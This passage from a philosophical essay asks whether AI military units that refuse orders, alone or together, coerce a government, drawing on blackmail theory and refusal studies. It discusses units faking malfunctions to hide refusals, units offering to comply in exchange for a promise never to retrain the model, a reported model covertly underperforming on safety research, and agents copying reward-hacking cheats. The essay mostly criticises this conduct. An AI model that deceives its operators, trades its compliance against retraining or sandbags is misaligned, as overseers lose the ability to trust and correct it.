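A concealed refusal is wrong because it is dishonest. Kiener distinguishes coercion from manipulation, and units that falsely report a malfunction are manipulating the ministry. The ministry may replace them with units from a distant city that will also refuse, and it loses the chance to answer the objection or take the dispute to court. Rawls treats openness as a pledge of sincerity, since it is hard to convince others that one is acting from conscience. If the units hide their refusal, investigators cannot easily tell whether they acted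 from conscience, had a defect or were sabotaged.

Rawls calls covert disobedience conscientious evasion, and gives the example of secretly breaking a fugitive slave law, which most people would now admire. Someone could argue that units ordered to fire should also fake a breakdown, because the ministry might look for other shooters after an open refusal. The lie might save lives that day, but afterwards operators could not trust a fault report from any copy, even when a weapon really had jammed, and would find it harder to detect copies that refused for bad reasons.

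### Binding oneself in advance

Schelling poses the most serious challenge to the three tests in the essay that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer cannot credibly claim that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, exceeding what the house is worth to them. The buyer can now truthfully say that $16,000 is the limit, and the seller has to accept it or keep the house.

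Such commitments work best when the other side can see them and nobody can undo them. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop leaves the other driver to prevent the crash. Before wage talks, union officials can stir up their members so much that the officials could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to. Management then faces a strike that the officials have made themselves unable to prevent.

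A trained model could serve as a commitment of this kind. Schelling describes an agent whose board has authorised a fixed price and cannot meet again for months, so the agent has no power to concede. The copies' dispositions are similarly hard to change on the spot. Schelling also observes that commitments are more convincing when they rest on a principle. A union that insists on a cost-of-living formula that produces $2.07½ is more believable than one that insists on exactly that figure. A principle such as "Never help to evict peaceful protesters" could make the copies' commitment more convincing in the same way.

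Suppose a company wants to stop governments from enforcing the decree. It trains its model to refuse such orders on principle, sells the model to the army and makes sure every minister knows what it will refuse. The copies would refuse even if nothing could change the government's mind, withhold only the eviction and ask for nothing in return. They would pass all three tests, yet the company might get everything it could have got by threatening. Testing whether the copies would refuse regardless doesn't help here, because a commitment works precisely when the other side believes that nothing will change it.

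The answer to this objection depends on why someone adopted the disposition. The buyer had no reason to make the bet except its effect on the seller. Schelling calls such a device a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side cannot see it. A soldier who resolves never to fire on a peaceful crowd has a reason for that resolution even if no minister ever learns of it. Nozick's question about motive therefore applies to the creation of the disposition as well as to the refusal. Someone who created it partly to make giving the order less attractive is in the same position as the employer who binds the firm to closing.

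The copies did not choose their dispositions, so the question is whether the developer that trained them meant their refusal as a threat, and its own account may not settle that. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson points out that coercers usually have to prepare. To coerce someone with a weapon, they have to acquire it, let the victim know about it and be ready for obvious countermeasures. A developer that wanted leverage over the decree would also have to prepare. It might press the army to disband its human units or sign an exclusive contract, since the army could otherwise use another force to get round the refusal. A developer that only wanted to keep its own machines out of evictions would have no reason to object to a second supplier. Telling the ministry in advance what the model will refuse is weaker evidence of coercion, because an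 honest developer would do that too.

The evidence will often be mixed. Schelling thought an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a commitment deliberately, by intuition or by accident. A developer may both want its machines to take no part in killing protesters and hope that governments that expect a refusal will never give the order.

Governments have no grounds for complaint if the developer hopes to deter them from giving the order to fire, because they lose nothing they had a right to. Countries that punish soldiers for obeying manifestly unlawful orders presumably also hope that leaders will find nobody to carry them out. The developer's motive matters much more for the eviction. If it trained the units to refuse so that elected governments couldn't enforce a lawful decree, and told those governments about the refusal for that purpose, then the developer has made something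 very like a threat, even though the units in the square have not.

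## Why might a demand be wrong when the refusal alone is not?

If the units are free to refuse the eviction, it seems odd that telling the minister what would change their answer could be wrong. The minister might even want to know. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated the same puzzle about the crime of blackmail.

*The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* (Levy, 2007) gives the standard case. A blackmailer has lawfully obtained photographs proving that a married man is having an affair. The blackmailer may send them to the man's wife, and may ask the man for $1,000, but threatening to send them unless he pays is a crime. The paradox of blackmail is how a permitted act and a permitted request can become wrong when combined. In the square, the permitted act would be refusing to clear the camp, and the request would be for the government to withdraw its decree or open an inquiry.

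Levy thinks the paradox lies in the conflict between a strong intuition that blackmail should be a crime and some strong arguments that it should be legal, not merely in an odd combination. One such argument is that the blackmailer is only selling something to a willing buyer. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, denies any contradiction, because the freedom to do something does not always include the freedom to sell it. Citizens, for example, may vote as they like but may not sell their votes. The law could treat a soldier's right to refuse on grounds of conscience the same way, protecting the refusal but not a trade in it. We would still need a reason why such refusals should not be for sale.

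### Where the puzzle applies

Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, starts from what he calls the threat principle. It holds that threatening an act is normally wrong if the act itself is wrong, and normally permissible otherwise. A threat to do something wrong, such as beating someone up, is extortion. Blackmail is the exception to the principle because the threat is wrong even though the threatened act is permissible.

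Berman also distinguishes unlawful acts from immoral ones. Telling a man's colleagues that he is gay is lawful but, Berman assumes, morally wrong, so a threat to tell them is wrong for the ordinary reason that the threatened act is wrong. Telling a woman that her husband is unfaithful may be morally permissible, which would make it much harder to explain why threatening to tell her is wrong.

The mass refusal is paradoxical only if nobody owed the government the eviction, perhaps because the supplier disclosed before the sale that the model would refuse contested evictions. If the units do owe the government the eviction, as human soldiers generally would, refusing is already wrong, and using the refusal to obtain an inquiry is a kind of extortion. The same is true of the linked refusal if someone owes the government a guarded border.

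The order to fire raises a different problem, because the units have a duty to refuse it. Berman points out that a conditional threat usually comes with a conditional offer, and that the offer may be the wrongful part. Units that promise to fire once the government opens an inquiry are offering to commit murder. Robinson, Cahill and Bartels report in *Competing Theories of Blackmail* that the philosopher Joel Feinberg explained some blackmail in a similar way. He thought citizens have a duty to report a killing, so anyone who offers to keep quiet about one for money is offering to breach that duty.

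### Other people's leverage

James Lindgren, a law professor, proposed in 1984 that blackmailers bargain with leverage that belongs to someone else. An unfaithful husband pays a blackmailer because of what his wife might do if she knew about the affair. The blackmailer keeps the money, and the wife gets neither the information nor any compensation. By contrast, a car owner who threatens to sue a careless driver is using their own claim.

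When the units link their refusal to a demand, the government gives way because the public needs a guarded border. The units have no claim to that security, so on Lindgren's account they are bargaining with something that belongs to the public.

A refusal that comes with a demand is less clear, because the protesters have the most at stake. Suppose the units offer to clear the camp if the ministry promises never to retrain the model. The units would be giving up the protesters' place in the square to get something for themselves, much as the blackmailer profits from the wife's grievance. If the units ask for an inquiry, they are at least trying to help the protesters. But the protesters did not ask them to negotiate, and might prefer keeping the camp to getting an inquiry.

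Berman offers a counterexample to Lindgren's view that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer uses someone else's leverage. Suppose Nazis threaten to march through Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them a large sum. Berman considers this blackmail, though the marchers are using only their own right to march. He also objects that Lindgren never explains why using someone else's leverage is wrong. A person who learns of an affair and says nothing leaves the wife uninformed, just as a paid blackmailer does, but few people would call that person's silence a crime.

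### What the offer reveals about motive

Berman's solution is that carrying out the blackmailer's threat would be wrong after all, because of the motive behind it. He calls this the evidentiary theory, since the threat is evidence of the motive. As Robinson and colleagues explain it, someone who really thought the wife should know would have told her. A blackmailer willing to keep quiet for $1,000 evidently does not think so, and would tell her only to punish the husband for not paying. Hurting people for that reason is wrong even when it is legal, so the threat principle holds.

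Suppose the units say that evicting the protesters would be a grave injustice to them, then offer to do it if the ministry promises never to retrain the model. The promise would do nothing for the protesters, so the offer is evidence that the units were refusing for some reason other than the injustice. An offer to act after an inquiry is much weaker evidence of bad faith, because the units may object to evicting the protesters without one.

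A willingness to trade does not prove that the objection was a pretence. A soldier who thinks the eviction is somewhat unjust might agree to carry it out if the government released 100 political prisoners. The soldier still objects to the eviction but thinks that leaving the prisoners in jail would be worse. Berman's theory handles this case well enough if investigators consider what the soldier asked for instead of treating every demand as proof of a bad motive.

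The motive is easier to see in the linked refusal, since the units have no objection to guarding the border. Robert Nozick, in a passage Berman quotes, describes a neighbour who plans to build a structure on their own land. If the neighbour really wants the structure, paying them not to build it is an ordinary purchase. But if they drew up the plan only to sell its cancellation, the buyer gets only relief from a problem that would not otherwise have existed. Units that leave the border in order to be asked back are like the neighbour with the sham plan, while units that sincerely object to the eviction are like the one who wants to build, even if the units name a price.

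Gordon treats the sham plan as the central case of blackmail. The blackmailer seeks out the secret only to get money or some other advantage from the victim, and wants to publish it only as a means to that end. She argues that economists and moral philosophers can both condemn this case, even though they disagree about others.

### Handing over responsibility

White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, asks why it should matter whether the threatened act is permissible. It plainly matters in some cases. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who does not hand in reports on time, but may not threaten to slash the employee's tyres, even if losing the job would be far worse. In another of White's pairs, which resembles Garnett's two pharmacists, a private investigator may ask for $1,000 to look into a theft, but a police detective, who already has a duty to do so, may not.

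According to White, several philosophers, including James Shaw, accept the strict rule that, other things equal, a threat wrongs its target if and only if the threatened act would be wrong anyway. Shaw's reason is roughly that people who are permitted to consider an option are entitled to consider it as if nobody would wrongfully punish them for choosing it. On this view, a minister deciding whether to keep the decree should not have to wonder whether the border guards will walk away, so the linked refusal wrongs the government. The rule is much more lenient toward the refusal with a demand, because if the units are free to refuse the eviction, they may also set a condition for carrying it out, however self-serving the condition.

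White rejects the strict rule because a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act is not. An author is free to burn the only copy of their own manuscript, but it would be wrong for them to threaten to burn it unless someone agreed to a date. White also doubts that a right to deliberate in safety can explain why such a threat is wrong. If a friend warns you that Ralph will punch anyone who mentions his nose, you can no longer mention it safely, but the friend has not wronged you.

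White proposes instead that a coercer hands the target a responsibility that the target should not have to bear. A mugger is responsible for making sure he shoots nobody. By saying "your money or your life", he makes that outcome depend on the victim's choice. The linked refusal has the same structure. The minister should not have to give up a decree to keep the border guarded, whoever has the duty to keep it guarded.

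This explanation also covers threats to do permissible things. Telling a woman about her husband's affair will cause a lot of pain, so anyone considering it should judge whether the pain is justified. A blackmailer instead decides based on whether the husband pays. White describes this as giving up the responsibility to judge, which a person can do even when telling her and staying silent are both permissible.

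Units that are free to refuse an eviction should weigh what will happen to the protesters against the court's ruling and the government's reasons. If they decide based on a promise about retraining, they are no longer weighing those things. Their demand may be wrong even if they had no duty to carry out the eviction. White discusses a millionaire who has no duty to pay for a child's operation but offers to do so if the mother will sleep with him. White thinks that this is an objectionable basis for deciding about the operation, and that the offer unfairly makes the mother answerable for the millionaire's decision.

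White's account fits the two forms of refusal better than the others do, because it explains why the linked refusal is wrong whatever the units ask for, while whether the refusal with a demand is wrong depends on the demand. But the account applies only if the units can exercise judgement. If they only follow a trained disposition, the criticism would have to apply to the developer that trained them to trade.

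### Why the disagreement continues

Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, suggests that theorists are dealing with two kinds of case. Many instances of criminal blackmail are no more puzzling than extortion, because the threatened act is unlawful even though it is not a crime. In the rest, such as a threat to reveal a celebrity's secret, Westen thinks people rely on the intuition behind the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be worse to aim at a harm than to cause the same harm as a side effect. People who share this intuition blame someone whose purpose is to inflict a harm, even if that person reasonably believes the harm is the lesser evil. Westen considers this a misuse of purpose and motive, which have a proper role elsewhere in criminal law, and expects blackmail to remain paradoxical until lawmakers accept this.

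If two forces are both free to refuse the eviction, one may refuse because it will not evict people and the other because it wants a concession. Either way, the camp is still in the square on the first morning. If Westen is right, people who condemn only the second force are reacting to its purpose, and the law should not punish it for that alone. Theorists who look for some further harm in the bargain will keep finding counterexamples. But if someone owed the government a guarded border, refusing to guard it until the government made a concession would be ordinary extortion, which Westen's argument does not defend.

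### What people judge to be blackmail

Most of these theorists appeal to moral intuitions that they expect their readers to share. Robinson and colleagues tested whether people have these intuitions. They gave 129 participants, with an average age of 25, 11 stories in which Brian threatens Victor. One questionnaire checked whether participants understood the stories as the researchers intended, for instance whether they thought Brian's motive was wrongful. Another asked whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, on a scale from –3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely).

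| What Brian threatens to do | What he demands | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Report that Victor killed a man | $1,000 | 2.5 |
| Post intimate photos of Victor online | Victor cuts down an ugly tree | 2.3 |
| Hand in proof that Victor cheated in a police entrance exam | $500 | 1.6 |
| Report that Victor killed a man | $1 | 1.5 |
| Reveal that Victor's expensive cupcakes come from a cheap mix | $10,000 | 1.3 |
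| Tell the head of an anti-smoking charity that Victor, an employee, smokes | $1,000 | 0.7 |
| Publish a damaging biography of Victor | $4,000 for the work already done | 0.2 |
| Foreclose on Victor's house | A penalty that the bank has authorised | –0.5 |
| Hand in proof that Victor cheated in a police entrance exam | Victor withdraws his application | –1.1 |
| Report Victor's drinking to their employer | Victor works sober, gets treatment and gives to charity | –1.6 |
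| Sue Victor for damaging Brian's car | $1,000, the cost of the repairs | –2.5 |

The researchers compared these answers with each theory's predictions, leaving out the biography, on which participants were split. Berman's theory matched the average verdict in nine of the other ten stories, Lindgren's in eight and Feinberg's in seven. George Fletcher's theory, that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer can keep coming back for more, matched six. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, matched all ten.

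Berman's theory did not predict participants' judgments about the foreclosure. Brian works for the bank and is in love with Victor's wife, and he hopes that she will leave Victor if they lose the house. His motive is bad, but 51.2% of participants would not have held him liable, and 39.5% would. They may have thought that an authorised demand remains legitimate whoever makes it. The units could not rely on that reasoning, because nobody has authorised them to negotiate over decrees.

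How large participants thought the demand was had almost no bearing on how liable they held Brian (typical correlation 0.01). The harm he threatened mattered more (correlation 0.41). If these patterns carried over to armed forces, people would not excuse the units for making a small demand, and would judge them more harshly for leaving the border open than for leaving a camp in place.

The scores somewhat overstate how well all the theories did. Every theory gave the same answer for the $1,000 demand over the killing and for the car repairs, and the researchers excluded 35 people who disagreed with either answer. That left only eight stories on which the theories differed, and Berman's matched seven of them. The exclusions also removed anyone who thought that even the standard case should be legal, although Robinson and colleagues argue that those people's other answers looked arbitrary.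 The study did not test the theories of Shaw and White, which came later. None of the stories involved a soldier, a government or a refusal to obey an order.

### The government may prefer a force that bargains

Robinson and colleagues also describe an awkward feature of blackmail, which is that a victim who pays seems better off for having had the choice. The blackmailer was free to expose the secret without asking for anything, and the victim presumably prefers paying to exposure.

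The same reasoning applies to the government. Suppose it values an eviction with no concession at 10 points, an eviction after an inquiry at 6, and no eviction at 0. If the units will refuse whatever it offers, the government gets 0. If they will act after an inquiry, it can get 6 by holding one. The government may therefore prefer units that would drop their objection in return for an inquiry, even though Berman and White would criticise them more than units that refuse unconditionally.

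One reply is that the comparison assumes the units would refuse whether or not they could bargain. If they would have cleared the camp had bargaining been impossible, the government would have had its 10 points, so the chance to bargain left it 4 points worse off. Gordon makes the same point about her central case, where the victim would be better off if nobody could sell silence, because the blackmailer would not have bothered to look for the secret. This reply does not apply to units that would have refused anyway.

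Bargaining could also make refusals more common. Suppose the government orders ten evictions a year, each worth 10 points to it, or 6 if the force first refuses and the dispute is settled with an inquiry. If the force refuses one eviction and never bargains, the government gets 90 points. If the force refuses one but bargains, the government gets 96. But if developers or operators learn that refusals win concessions, they may build or configure forces that refuse more often. With four refusals a year, each settled with an inquiry, the government gets six evictions at 10 points and four at 6, for a total of 84. Although it gains from bargaining in each dispute, it ends the year with less than the 90 points it would get from a force that refuses once and never bargains. With these numbers, the government is worse off if bargaining leads to three or more refusals a year.

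The order to fire shows why the government's preference cannot determine whether a demand is wrong. A government that wants the protesters dead would welcome units that will shoot in exchange for an inquiry, but the protesters would much rather face units that refuse whatever they are offered. Lindgren's theory has trouble explaining why using other people's leverage is wrong, but it does draw attention to people outside the bargain who may be harmed by it.

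### Demands about the order itself

The two stories about the police exam suggest that what is demanded matters. Brian holds the same evidence and makes the same threat in both, but participants leaned towards holding him liable when he wanted $500 and against it when he wanted Victor to withdraw. The demand may not explain all of this difference, because the second story also describes Victor as remorseful, and Brian gains nothing from the withdrawal.

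White offers a reason for the difference. A man named Red knows that a woman named Gold is having an affair. It seems wrong for him to threaten to tell her spouse unless she pays him, but not wrong in the same way to threaten to tell unless she confesses. If Red thinks the spouse ought to know, that reason supports both demanding a confession and telling the spouse. If he demands money instead, he lets the payment decide whether he tells the spouse, which he should judge on its merits.

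By this standard, units can ask the ministry to cancel the eviction order, because their objection already implies that it should be cancelled. A demand for an inquiry can also meet the standard if they object because nobody has heard the protesters' complaints. A demand for a promise about retraining fails it, because the promise would not make the eviction any fairer.

American law contains a similar rule. Robinson and colleagues quote a Pennsylvania statute, based on the Model Penal Code, that makes it a crime to coerce people by threatening to expose their secrets or withhold official action. An official has a defence if they believed withholding the action was justified and wanted only to make the other person behave in a way reasonably related to the circumstances, such as by stopping misconduct or righting a wrong. Both parts of this defence are useful here, though the drafters were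 not thinking of machines that refuse a government's orders. The demand has to fit the dispute, and the threatened act has to be justified.

If the units say "withdraw the order and we will resume", they must have stopped guarding the border as well as refusing the order. Limiting their demand to the withdrawal of that order does not justify leaving the border.

White allows an exception that could cover the order to fire. He presumes that threatening to do something wrong is itself wrong, but he thinks this presumption can give way when the threat is meant to stop someone from doing what they have a duty not to do. Even then, the threat should be a last resort. Units might therefore be justified in leaving the border to prevent a massacre if refusing to shoot had not been enough, for example because the government was sending other gunmen. The exception would not cover leaving the border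 to stop the eviction, because the government has no duty to abandon a lawful decree.

A demand to withdraw the decree goes further than a demand to cancel the order, because it would also stop the government from sending human police. To make it, the units must also believe that nobody else should carry out the eviction, and the government and the courts have already decided that question.

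## Are a thousand identical refusals one act or many?

If one unit refuses to clear the camp, the government loses very little, because it has 999 others. The eviction fails only if nearly all of them refuse. Anyone who claims the units coerced the government therefore has to identify who did it, since no unit could have done it alone and the units may never have acted as a group. The answer depends largely on what connects the refusals.

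### The arithmetic of refusing together

Suppose a force has n units and each refuses a certain kind of order with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two units' decisions. It is 0 if knowing what one unit did is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if they always do the same thing. The variance of the share of units that refuse, which measures how widely that share swings from one order to the next, is

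p(1 − p) × (r + (1 − r)/n)

This follows from the variance of the number of units refusing. Each of the n units contributes p(1 − p) to that variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of units contributes r times as much. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share refusing.

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. A general can therefore make the share of refusals more predictable by adding soldiers who decide independently, but gains almost nothing by adding highly correlated copies. The table uses n = 1,000 and p = 0.05, so on average 50 units refuse.

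| Correlation between units (r) | Standard deviation of the share refusing | Size of an independent force that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 percentage points | 91 |
| 0.1 | 7 percentage points | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 percentage points | 2 |
| 1 | 22 percentage points | 1 |

If the units' refusals are perfectly correlated (r = 1), the force behaves like one soldier, with a 5% chance that every unit refuses and a 95% chance that none does. Even at r = 0.1, the share of a thousand units that refuses is about as unpredictable as it would be among ten independent soldiers.

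The same r can describe quite different forces. A correlation of 0.5 would result if the copies decided as one on half of all orders and independently on the other half. The whole force would then refuse 2.5% of orders. The correlation would also be about 0.5 if roughly one order in ten were refused by about half the units and the rest were refused by none. That force would always leave its commander more than 400 units. A ministry that wants to know whether it could face a total refusal therefore needs test results for particular orders.

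The correlation also depends on what the ministry already knows. Before any tests, one unit's refusal is strong evidence that the model objects to evictions and that the other units will refuse too. But if the ministry has tested the model on the same order several hundred times, in the same circumstances, and it refused 97% of the time, the ministry learns almost nothing about the other units from one more refusal. We would expect this pattern from copies that share a disposition and do not influence one another. If they did influence one another, a refusal in the square would still change the odds that the next unit refuses, whatever tests of isolated copies had found.

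### How alike copies refuse

Most published studies of refusal estimate p, not r. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans wrote questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. Outright refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Nova 2 Lite. Some models also answered vaguely or changed the subject, up to 21.3% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83.3% of the questions when it reasoned before answering and 41.6% when it did not, so an operator might double the refusal rate of every unit at once by changing one setting.

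The questions were all requests for information, not orders to act. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that wants military models never to refuse, and they picked questions likely to provoke refusals, so rates in everyday use would presumably be lower. The rates also don't measure how alike the copies of a model are. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% of the questions, which could happen if every copy refused the same 100 questions or if each copy had about a 45% chance of refusing any question.

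Different models seem to refuse different things. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, after screening out violent content. Refusals were rare and followed no common pattern. DeepSeek R1, which refused least in the veterans' test, refused questions in nine of the twelve categories in this one, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none. In two other models, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger refusals. A force that mixed several models would probably refuse less uniformly than a force of copies.

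Repeated runs of one model give better evidence about r. Larsen tested four small models at several settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely word, yet 4.9% to 12% of requests still got different kinds of answer across five runs. Some of this variation came from rounding differences in the hardware and some from inconsistent grading. At a temperature of 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that answers some requests at zero temperature and returns the same refusal on every run. The designers of a force would therefore partly choose how correlated its refusals are.

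Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) uses about 10,000 harmless prompts that look somewhat risky, grouped into close paraphrases. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused just under 5% of them. By the paper's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals clashed badly with its answers to similar prompts, against 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure relies partly on each model's own word probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but two forces with the same p could evidently behave very differently.

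In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing one trigger word with a harmless synonym cut refusals of harmless prompts by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that the effect of wording varies by model. Rewording a user's claim to be a lawyer barely changed the number of refusals in one small model (11 and 12 out of 200) but raised it from 34 to 57 in another.

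This sensitivity doesn't necessarily make copies behave differently from one another. If the ministry sends the same text to all 1,000 units and one word in it makes some refuse, that word will probably make most of the others refuse too, and a reworded order might get most of them to comply. But a unit at the front of the square may see children among the tents while a unit at the rear sees only other machines, and the two might respond differently.

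A thousand apparent refusals can be a single act if one filter causes them all. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals that a model writes itself from those imposed by filters on its inputs and outputs. On one set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to the model Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. If a filter on a central server blocked the eviction order, the units would never receive it, and the filter's refusal would be the only one, however many machines stood idle.

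### Shared dispositions and contagion

In a November 2026 report, "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", OpenAI documented a disposition that copies of GPT-6 Astra appear to share. TheZvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The researchers gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, presenting one as safety research and the other as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

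According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

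Training therefore seems to have given the copies a common tendency, so they didn't need to communicate. Their behavior resembles the concealed refusal more than the announced one, since Astra often did less without telling the user. The copies were also far from unanimous. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

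Copies can also come to act alike by following one another's example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents running on one model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the agents saw.

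In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Messages could also reduce cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest warning, and 2 did after two. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they had seen a cheat accepted.

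Vaid studied cheating, and refusals might spread more or less easily. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to cheat the grading system, others adopted the method through a shared library, and some challenged it without human prompting. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% acted as whistleblowers, and their protests included boycotts. This suggests that agents in constant contact can still end up on opposite sides.

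Outside a controlled experiment, it is hard to tell whether agents act alike because they share a disposition or because they influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines a real incident in which agents picked up exploits from a message board, but agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. An investigator of a mass refusal would face the same difficulty if the units had exchanged messages before refusing.

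None of these experiments put a model in charge of weapons, and most concerned chat requests or computer code. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found very few published papers that test models against the laws of war. One, by Mavi and colleagues, tests whether models refuse unlawful targeting orders. Refusing such an order in a written test is different from refusing it in a crowded square, with live camera images and commanders repeating the order. The value of r for a real force is unknown.

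### Does acting alike amount to acting in concert?

Military law punishes joint disobedience much more severely than individual disobedience. Under Article 94 of the American military code, anyone who "with intent to usurp or override lawful military authority" refuses orders "in concert with any other person" commits mutiny, which a court-martial can punish with death. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice lists six months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge as the maximum for failing to obey an ordinary lawful order. Wilfully disobeying a warrant officer carries up to two years.

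Soldiers can act in concert without a plan. According to *UCMJ Article 94*, a law firm's guide to the offence, the insubordination need not be preconceived or violent, and a court may infer the intent. If one soldier in a platoon lays down a baton, and the others see this and do the same one after another, they could be acting in concert.

If the same soldiers heard the order in separate rooms and all refused on grounds of conscience, they would have done the same thing, but not together. AI copies with no contact are like these soldiers, while copies that see one another's status reports and refuse because others have refused are more like the platoon.

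A joint refusal is mutiny only if the units intend to usurp or override lawful authority. Units that refuse only the eviction, and carry out every other order, are not trying to take command. A prosecutor could reply that a whole force that refuses a lawful order has overridden it, whatever the force intended. But if that were enough, any joint refusal of a lawful order would be mutiny, and the requirement of intent would add very little. The linked refusal is easier to classify, because the units leave the border in order to reverse a decision that belongs to the government.

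The result is different for an order to fire on peaceful protesters. Human soldiers who met the night before and agreed to refuse it would plainly be acting in concert, but they would not be overriding lawful authority, because no one has lawful authority to give that order.

American competition law requires more than the platoon's kind of concerted action. It forbids firms from agreeing to restrain trade but generally leaves each free to choose its own customers, so courts must distinguish agreement from coincidence. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount Distributing* (1954), the owner of a suburban Baltimore cinema sued film companies that had all refused to let the cinema show new releases first. There was no direct evidence of an agreement, and the jury sided with the companies. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict, holding that parallel behaviour does not conclusively prove an agreement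 and is not itself an offence.

Wisehart (1954) explains in *Regulation of Business-Sherman Act-Conscious Parallelism of Action* that this left juries to decide whether to infer a conspiracy from the facts. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Each company might have had its own reasons to stay out, so the Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, which made such cases harder to bring.

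Parallel conduct is good evidence of an agreement only if it would be surprising without one. A unanimous refusal by 1,000 independent soldiers would strongly suggest a plot or some other link between them, but copies that always decide alike would be unanimous without any contact. Suppose an investigator starts with a 1% suspicion of conspiracy and assumes that conspirators would certainly all refuse. If the copies had a 30% chance of all refusing without conspiring, seeing 1,000 refusals should raise that suspicion to only about 3%. Messages between the units would be much better evidence, as would a refusal to do work that isolated copies will do.

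### Many acts, one policy or a group act

We could describe the mass refusal as a thousand acts with a common cause. If a thousand drivers learned the wrong speed limit from the same manual, they might all break the law on the same day, and the police could still issue a thousand fines. This description works well when a unit that sees children refuses and the one behind it does not, but less well when local circumstances make no difference. Someone would have to correct each driver separately, whereas a developer can retrain one model and load it onto every unit.

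That makes the refusals look more like one policy carried out many times. A bank that decides not to lend to arms dealers has made one decision, even if its branches turn away a thousand applicants. An applicant who wants the decision changed should complain to head office rather than the clerk. If training settled how the units would respond to evictions, each refusal in the square applies a decision that someone, most likely the developer, may have made months earlier.

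Unlike most policies, though, some dispositions were never chosen by anyone. OpenAI did not want Astra to do worse work on safety research, and its researchers could not establish exactly why it did. Astra behaved about as consistently as if it were following a badly enforced policy, but nobody had adopted one. If the units refuse evictions because of a similar accident of training, the government can blame the developer for carelessness, but not for deciding to obstruct the decree.

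The refusals might also be a group act without a group agent. A group agent is a body, such as a court or a company, that can make its own decisions and act on them. Frightened depositors who all withdraw their savings can make a bank fail, though none of them could do it alone and they never decided to do it as a group. In the same way, the units together stop an eviction that no single unit could stop.

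The comparison with a bank run is weak because depositors rush to the bank when they expect others to do so, whereas isolated copies would refuse whatever the others did. If the units' refusals didn't depend on one another, saying that the units stopped the eviction together may mean only that their separate refusals added up. Vaid's agents are better candidates for a group act because they changed their behaviour after seeing what teammates had done.

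When isolated copies of a deliberately trained model all refuse an order, their refusals seem best described as a single policy, because changing the model would end them all and persuading one unit would not. On this view, a thousand refusals do more damage than one but are not a thousand separate wrongs, and a complaint of coercion should be directed at whoever chose the policy. If the units follow one another's lead, their interaction explains more of the outcome, and blaming only whoever chose the policy becomes less convincing.

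### If each copy knows the others will refuse

A human soldier who refuses to help evict a camp can usually assume that someone else will do it, so the soldier avoids taking part and the camp is still cleared. An AI soldier that knows the rest of the force runs on the same model cannot assume this. If it refuses, the others probably will too, and the camp will stay.

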